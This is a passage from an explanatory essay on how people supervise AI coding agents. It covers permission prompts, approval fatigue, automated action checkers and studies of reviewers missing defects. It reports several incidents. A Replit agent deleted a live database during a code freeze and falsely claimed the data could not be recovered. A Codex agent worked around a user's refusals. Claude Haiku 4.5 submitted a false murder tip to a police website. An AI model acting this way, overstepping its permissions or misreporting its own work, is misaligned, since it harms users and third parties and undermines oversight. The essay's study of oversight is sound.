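Green's alternative would settle more of this before anyone's payments stop. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. He suggests testing the oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do it. Approval would be slow, and Green requires it only for high-stakes uses.

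An agency planning a new fraud score could run such an experiment before December 2027, though Article 14 doesn't require it. The agency could give officers claims it has already investigated, and compare how often they override wrong scores with how often they override right ones. If the two rates are about the same, the agency should give its officers better evidence or stop using the score.

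## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

The benefits officer might review fifty claims in a day. A developer who uses a coding agent, which writes and runs code, may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in that time, usually while trying to finish something else. The AI Act rarely covers these approvals, but researchers can study them more easily than the officer's decisions because the software can record every answer.

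Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve its riskier actions. An automated checker now reviews most of these actions instead, unless the user chooses otherwise.

### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and a notice that the command requires approval. The developer can answer yes, yes without being asked again about similar commands, or no. She can also attach a comment to a plain yes or no.

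Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time supports what Endsley calls perception, but does little for comprehension or projection. The developer sees the command, but not which files it will change or whether the changes can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

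Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of the script's editing command, which the agent could use on other files too.

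Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these numbers can't show how often approval fails. But they suggest that asking for approval too often and giving users too little information are both problems.

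According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested how well a command's text can guide the decision. It paired each dangerous task with a safe one that had the same request and command but ran a harmless program. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both versions alike. Observing the command's effects reduced both harm and needless refusals.

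A person reading the same text would have the same difficulty, because the command to delete "orders_archive" looks identical on a test copy and on the live database.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice danger when the command does reveal it. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

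The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's checker, a separate AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published both totals and the number of commands that only one of them caught, so the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
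| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the checker both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The checker alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added about half a percentage point.

The person might have added more if the person and the checker had made unrelated mistakes. At a rate of 13.6%, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the checker missed, but they caught six. These commands were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

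Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention of a person who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth one and may have been careless from the start.

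Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue that built up during it can't be the main explanation. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but judging by these figures, most of the problem would remain.

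### How far the result reaches

The experiment probably underestimates careful developers. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and because the codebase was artificial, they lacked the main advantage a person has over a checker, which is knowing things that aren't on the screen, such as the tax export.

Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work may look reasonable. The experiment also tested only one type of decision, whether to approve a single command, so it doesn't show how well the same people would judge a plan or spot a fault in finished code.

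The checker did slightly worse on mistakes from real work. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The person who gave the instruction is better placed to judge whether they agreed. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression".

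Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the checker. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it doesn't rely on an artificial codebase.

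Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was making its own checker the default. In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has no such interest, agreed that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker had still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim about the checker's resistance to attackers.

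The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these limits are unlikely to reverse it for routine work. The experiment is weaker evidence about consequential work, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as deleting a table from a shop's live database. The advice makes sense if the developer uses what she knows about the shop, but if she only reads the command, she may do no better than the testers.

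### Why approving 97% proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

By that standard, a 97% approval rate is low. Users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests, and at least 29 of those refusals would have to be for reasons other than danger. For example, users might dislike the agent's approach or want to run the command themselves.

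The approval rate also barely changes with the share of dangerous commands a reviewer catches. Suppose two reviewers approve every harmless request, but one catches all the dangerous commands and the other catches only 13.6%, as the testers did. With one dangerous command in 1,000, their approval rates would be 99.90% and 99.99%. Ordinary disagreements about style would hide a difference that small.

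A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive, because automated reviewers approve nearly everything too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews certain actions in Codex in place of the user. OpenAI says this agent approves around 99% of the actions that reach it.

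Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 93% for Claude Code. The rise to 97% could mean that people had become less attentive, or that the agent had improved and was making fewer requests worth refusing. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so the researchers planted a dangerous one in the experiment.

A reasonable person might stop reading the prompts if, as assumed above, only one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day and gives each one 70 seconds, the time an earlier example allowed for a proper review, spends nearly two hours a day on them. She meets a dangerous command about once every ten working days, after some 19 hours of reviewing. That is a good use of her time if the command would destroy seven years of tax records but not if it would delete a temporary file, and she can't tell which it will be before she reads the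 prompt.

### Plans get more refusals than commands

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Rejecting a plan means something different from refusing a single action, so these rates don't show that people give plans 13 times as much attention.

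According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who turns down a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. Turning down a plan this way is closer to editing than to vetoing. A plan also gives a developer much more to disagree with than a single command does, because it contains many choices, and she may send the whole plan back over one of them even if she accepts the rest.

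People may also see plans as their part of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who leave the choice of commands to the agent have little reason to object to a particular command. Users who want to be involved are also probably more likely to request a plan, and they would probably reject more of whatever they saw.

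Attention may still account for part of the difference, because plans appear less often than commands and include more explanation. But the 39% figure shows only that people engage with plans, not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

If the agent had sent the developer a plan to free up storage by removing unused tables, she could have asked how it would decide which tables were unused. That question might have saved "orders_archive" before the agent selected it for removal. But removing unused tables sounds sensible, so she could just as easily have approved the plan before the agent had chosen which tables to remove.

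### From approving to watching

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

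A more worrying interpretation is that experienced users have mostly stopped checking the agent's actions. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent at the prompt and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if people stepped in less often overall. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, according to the study.

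Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support the optimistic reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

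Each reading is probably true of some people, and averages can't separate the two groups. They also don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That is right but incomplete, because a supervisor must also be paying attention. Uber's operator in Tempe was in a position to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

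The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. They give the supervisor a cue that silent automation does not. But they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and an agent that has read a comment calling "orders_archive" obsolete may not think it needs to ask.

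The February figures may also overstate how often the agent stops to ask clarifying questions today. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode in which the checker reviews actions, now the default, encourages the agent to keep working instead.

The estimate used earlier, that about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, comes from the same study. Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. The researchers saw each action without the rest of the session, and some actions may have been part of tests.

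The figure covers all actions, including many that would never trigger a prompt. Claude Code doesn't usually ask before it reads a file in the project, for instance, so irreversible actions probably make up a larger share of the requests that people see. Even so, most requests are probably for reversible actions. If software could reliably pick out the irreversible ones, a person could review those and ignore most of the rest, but the text of a command often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone.

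### What developers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some respondents chose more than one answer.

About three-quarters of participants (76.6%) checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. More than half (56.1%) would never grant full administrator access, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Although 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion, only 23.4% ruled it out.

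This is a sensible way to ration attention, as long as people can tell which requests are risky. But a command like "python3 setup.py" doesn't show whether the file deletes anything. One interviewee described approving an action, only for the agent to do something different from what they expected.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' refusal of only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two groups were different, and the survey respondents were volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most developers do. People may also overestimate how careful they are, as they overestimate their situational awareness. A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

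Most survey respondents (82.2%) said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers were working in an environment set up for a study, so some may have approved the dangerous command because they thought it couldn't hurt anyone.

Even so, the low catch rate seems to extend beyond one company's experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most actions that went beyond the original request. Permission rules that users wrote in advance blocked even less of this overreach than approving actions one at a time.

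Interviewees gave practical reasons for paying less attention. One said that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but lost interest after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat such approvals as preferences. A developer who approved forty similar requests may have wanted all forty, or may have just wanted to finish work for the day, and software that learns from her answers would get the same data in both cases.

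Refusals can be ambiguous too, because the user may object to one command or to the whole idea. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. Looking for another route may be what the user wants if they objected only to one command, but it ignores an objection to the whole idea.

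In Claude Code, refusing an action without a comment usually stops the agent. If the developer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. For example, a developer might refuse a request to delete "orders_archive" and write "finance needs this table". Because that comment covers only one table, the agent may next ask to delete "invoices_archive". The comment "Don't delete any business records" would have covered both tables.

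## Reviewing what a software agent has already done

A developer who lets a coding agent run without permission prompts often first sees its work when it is finished. By then it is too late to stop the agent from, for example, deleting a database table. But much of what these agents produce is new code, which she can still fix or reject before anyone relies on it, as long as she notices the problem. The hardest errors to notice are silent defects, which cause no failed tests, warnings or visible faults.

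### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people find silent defects in an agent's code. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three.

The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. A function had to pass these checks before participants could hand it in, but they couldn't see what the checks tested. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

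Participants readily identified the visible failures, since a comment pointed to each one. Excluding one task that had no usable result, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished function at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### A refund that disappeared

One function had to combine approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges into a total for each member. The defective version treated a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it.

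Suppose a member pays a $40 charge and then gets a full refund. Her total should be zero, but the defective code returns $40. Anyone who tested the code with an approved charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once.

Other sensible tests would have missed the refund defect. A single $40 charge gives $40 in both the correct and the defective version, and adding a cancelled $25 charge doesn't change either total, because both versions correctly ignore cancellations. Participants often reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work, but neither would necessarily have involved refunds. Someone who tests cancellations has thought about the requirements and may feel thorough without having tested the broken rule.

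This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes held in the same room. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. To find this by testing, a participant had to try two classes where one ended exactly when the other began. Average confidence on this task was 4.08, almost the same as the 4.13 average for all the silent defects.

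### Where the checking stopped

Participants did more than the minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what the participants did and where each unsuccessful review went wrong.

| What happened in the 43 failures | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
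| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In the first two groups, which make up 29 of the 43 failures, participants never examined a particular requirement. After the checks passed, one of them "assumed the solution was correct." Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they examined risks specific to the task, and in two of the other 31.

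In Endsley's terms, most of these were failures of perception, because the evidence of the defect never appeared on the screen. They were also partly failures of projection, because a person has to imagine how code might fail before choosing a test that would show it. The five participants who exposed a defect without realising it failed at comprehension.

Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. This can work if they understand what the tests cover, but if the agent got the refund rule wrong, its tests may contain the same error.

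After the first round, participants saw the results for their first three functions. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore probably a better guide to ordinary work, where nobody has just told the reviewer about a missed defect. Such feedback might help, though practice could also explain the improvement.

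### Time, skill and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so five more minutes of review would not necessarily have found the other defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

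The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among self-described beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so one more fix would raise either group's rate by seven or eight percentage points.

Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. People who often delegate work to agents may get plenty of practice accepting code without learning which of it was wrong. A sample of 36 could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

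Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In the first round it averaged 4.30 when they fixed it and 4.12 when they missed it, and seeing their results did not significantly improve its calibration. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this less than I usually do?" than "Am I sure?" But participants gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have led them to rate themselves as more thorough.

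### One success after a failure

A failed check might make people more suspicious of the agent's next piece of work. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came between the two, they fixed one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to relax it. This would fit the laboratory research on complacency.

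They call the evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a few weak programmers could account for much of the difference. The drop is also larger than the explanation predicts. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the benefit of the failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%.

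The paper's totals also differ by one. It reports a 40% success rate for the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 fixes, but the fixes in the two groups, 12 and one, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate rises from 9% to 18%.

### What experienced developers do

The participants were working on small, artificial tasks, and at least one said little was at stake. Professional developers know their own code better and are responsible for it when it fails. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

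The researchers found four forms of oversight, two of which come before the agent starts. In "a priori control", developers set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In "co-planning", they work out an approach with the agent and split the job into small pieces. Developers rarely used the third form, monitoring the agent while it works, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. They talked most about the fourth, reviewing the result.

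Developers found the agent's code hard to review because they had not written it. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. One developer, who had to explain the code to colleagues whose own work depended on it, still insisted, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others barely reviewed prototypes, which seems reasonable if nobody will rely on the code.

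Many of the developers used shortcuts, and the experiment helps to show how each can fail:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A plan for the billing function could correctly say that refunds reduce the total, while the code ignored them.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Every silent defect in the experiment passed the required checks.
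- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations. The defect in the class-merging function was one extra character, "<=" instead of "<".
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. Beginners had the lowest success rate in the experiment.

The second shortcut is safer at work than it was in the laboratory, because developers can read their tests and add missing ones, though several said the shortcut was only as good as the tests. The fourth is harder to defend, because reading every line is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the language well enough to spot unusual code. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

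Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answers more when they were similar. Comparing answers is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. That describes the work fairly, but a necessary shortcut can still be unsafe for a billing system, and the interviews did not measure how many defects got through.

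### Seven stages of supervision

In 2026, Park and colleagues used the workflows of the 19 developers they studied to adapt Sheridan's model into seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. If a developer finds a problem during review, she can give the agent new instructions (Teach) or change the code herself (Manual Fix), and then she reviews the code again.

Review is iterative. One participant first checked how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. Another said that a plan can't capture everything a developer intends, so some gaps appear only in the result. The billing defect is a different kind of gap, because the written requirements did cover refunds.

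The last stage, Update Assets, replaces Sheridan's learning stage. In it, a developer may record a lesson in a file that the agent reads before later tasks. A written rule about refunds may prevent the same mistake next time, but it doesn't ensure that the developer understands the billing code better. One developer in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed occasionally rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

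The researchers explained Sheridan's stages to participants before asking them to draw their own, which may have influenced the drawings. Participants also chose tasks they could pursue in about 40 minutes, so the model may fit less well when an agent works for days.

### Do professionals still keep close control?

A year earlier, developers appeared to supervise agents much more closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 between August and October 2025, and concluded that professionals did not "vibe code", which means trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

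Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system. Developers typically gave an agent about two steps at a time. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

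The finding now holds only in part. Developers still seem to control what an agent should build. In Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, Park and colleagues found people putting more effort into plans, such as by listing which files the agent could change and what it must leave alone. But some used a detailed plan so that they could stop watching, and one described letting agents run "for days without interruption".

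Developers had also handed much of the reviewing to other agents. Some used models from several companies because they thought each model missed different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security problems, missing tests and unnecessary complexity. One developer looked at a change only after agents had checked it for obvious mistakes and departures from the task. Others inspected the code themselves after several rounds of automated review, since "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Claude Code's switch from permission prompts to an automated checker is part of the same shift from human to automated review.

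The size of the shift is hard to estimate. Huang and colleagues' participants knew they were being observed, which may have made them more careful. Park and colleagues relied on forum posts, mostly from communities devoted to two coding agents, whose members may delegate more than other professionals. Close control was not universal even in 2025, since the interviews that revealed the four shortcuts took place that summer.

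Huang and colleagues expected better tools to reduce line-by-line review but thought production software would still need human supervision. So far both expectations look right. A separate agent with the written requirements might well test a refund, and could do the same for every function, a task that might bore a person. The experiment did not include such a reviewer, so it shows how people perform when they have to think of the test themselves.

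### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent's false statement about its own work nearly convinced a user that his data was permanently lost. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. Gizmodo reports that he began posting about the project on 11 July, and that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs.

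On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change. The database held executive contacts, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin could see the agent's messages and soon knew about the deletion. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce a plausible explanation like this whether or not it matches what caused the action.

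The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that "the rollback did work". According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, he could have lost the data if he had believed the message and given up.

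The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as reversing database changes. The guide also referred to the "development environment", so it may not have settled whether a rollback would restore live data, but it gave him a good reason to try. The data was later recovered, showing that the agent had been wrong.

The false statement persisted in some news coverage. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still says that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, although it also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

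Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it limits what the agent can damage even when the user is not watching.

### A false tip about a murder

Lemkin noticed the deletion because the data was his. In July 2026, an agent's mistake affected people who didn't know an agent was involved. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case.

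Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the false tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notification to 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

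The spam label kept the tip from investigators and left them no reason to look for it. The label also does not show that anyone had recognised the tip as false, since a filter can reject a message for other reasons. The police needed Anthropic's notice to know what to search for. They could then use the website's own records to check where the tip had gone, without relying on the company's account.

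Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notice, describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The police records support that description of the tip. But that outcome depended on the website rejecting the tip. If investigators had received it, they might have spent weeks on a false lead before learning its source. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the police's complaint that the company did not tell them for months.

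A developer reviewing code can run another test, but the police could not review an agent's work they did not know about, so Anthropic had to find the submission in its own records and warn them. A company that lets agents act on other people's websites needs to check its records soon enough for a warning to be useful.

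## Interfaces and working rules meant to keep supervisors informed

Anthropic could trace the false murder tip because it had records of what its model had done. Many supervisors have similar records, but these records are often too long to read. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a team of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

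Researchers have tried redesigning these records, having the agent ask for confirmation at better moments, and letting people set permissions in advance. These changes can make supervisors feel more confident or finish sooner without helping them catch more of the agent's errors.

| Remedy | Errors caught | Confidence or preference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned record of the agent's steps | 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same as with the original record | Higher confidence, especially among people who missed an error | 5% less, but the difference is uncertain |
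| Confirmations during a task as well as at the end | Not compared | 81% preferred them | 13.5% less |
| Permission rules written in advance | About 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions blocked | No clear difference in sense of control | No clear difference |

### Redesigning the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its plan, actions and reasons beside screenshots. The researchers first watched 12 people use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the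 official website but decided to trust it.

A second study, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly, and a flowchart of the plan won't show that.

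The researchers built their final version around the list of requirements. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong, using the original record for four and the new one for the other four.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new record, compared with 35 (72.9%) with the previous one. The averages published for each type of answer imply that both additional correct judgments came from people accepting correct answers they might otherwise have rejected. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version.

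With the new record, people's average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one. They took 221 seconds per answer instead of 233, and 230 seconds instead of 271 when they caught an error. The study had 12 participants, too few for the accuracy or speed results to rule out the possibility that the record had no effect.

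The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The new record made that account quicker to read but gave people no better evidence that it was true.

The list of assumptions seems more useful. If the agent's request to delete "orders_archive" had included the line "Assumed that a table with no recent writes is unused", the developer might have thought of the tax export. But the agent, or another model, would first have to identify the assumption.

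### What transparent displays add

These results fit earlier research on explanations, from which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI system's behaviour often fails to improve people's understanding, their decisions or their judgement of when to rely on the system. Green's survey of government algorithms had already found cases where explanations increased trust in wrong advice.

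More information also takes effort to use. Five of the 12 people in the final experiment were still overwhelmed by how much they had to check, and six found the new interface hard to learn. The students in Kaber and Endsley's study had a similar problem comparing the computer's suggestions with their own while the boxes kept moving.

A display can add a fact or an explanation, and the two probably have different effects. The word "ascending" on Vincennes's large screens would have given the captain a radar measurement that contradicted what his crew was telling him. When an agent makes a mistake, its explanation of its own work usually repeats the assumption that led to the mistake. The database's log of which programs read the table would help the developer more than another paragraph from the agent.

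### When to ask for confirmation

Many agents show the user the result only after finishing the whole task, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Asking the user to check every step prevents this but takes up the time the agent was meant to save. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for finding the schedule of checks between these extremes that takes the least time.

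They based it on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. People usually looked at the result first. If it seemed wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

Suppose a task has n steps, each building on the one before, and the agent gets each step right with probability p. A check takes c seconds, inspecting one step takes d seconds, and redoing one step takes r seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the expected cost is

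c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m × d + (n − m + 1) × r]

where m is the first wrong step and the sum runs from m = 1 to n. This is a simplified version, because it assumes that the agent gets the redone steps right. The full model allows for new errors and works backwards from the last step to find the best places to check. The model can ignore the time needed to explain a correction, because the user has to explain it wherever the check falls.

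Suppose an agent prepares a sales report in four steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. A check takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10 seconds, and redoing a step takes two minutes.

| First wrong step | Probability | Time to find it and redo the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 + 480 = 490 seconds |
| 2 | 9% | 20 + 360 = 380 seconds |
| 3 | 8.1% | 30 + 240 = 270 seconds |
| 4 | 7.3% | 40 + 120 = 160 seconds |

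Weighted by their probabilities, these times add up to about 117 seconds, so the average total with a single check at the end is 137 seconds. Adding a check after step 2 lowers the total to 115 seconds, because an early mistake no longer spoils steps 3 and 4. Checking after every step raises it to 132 seconds.

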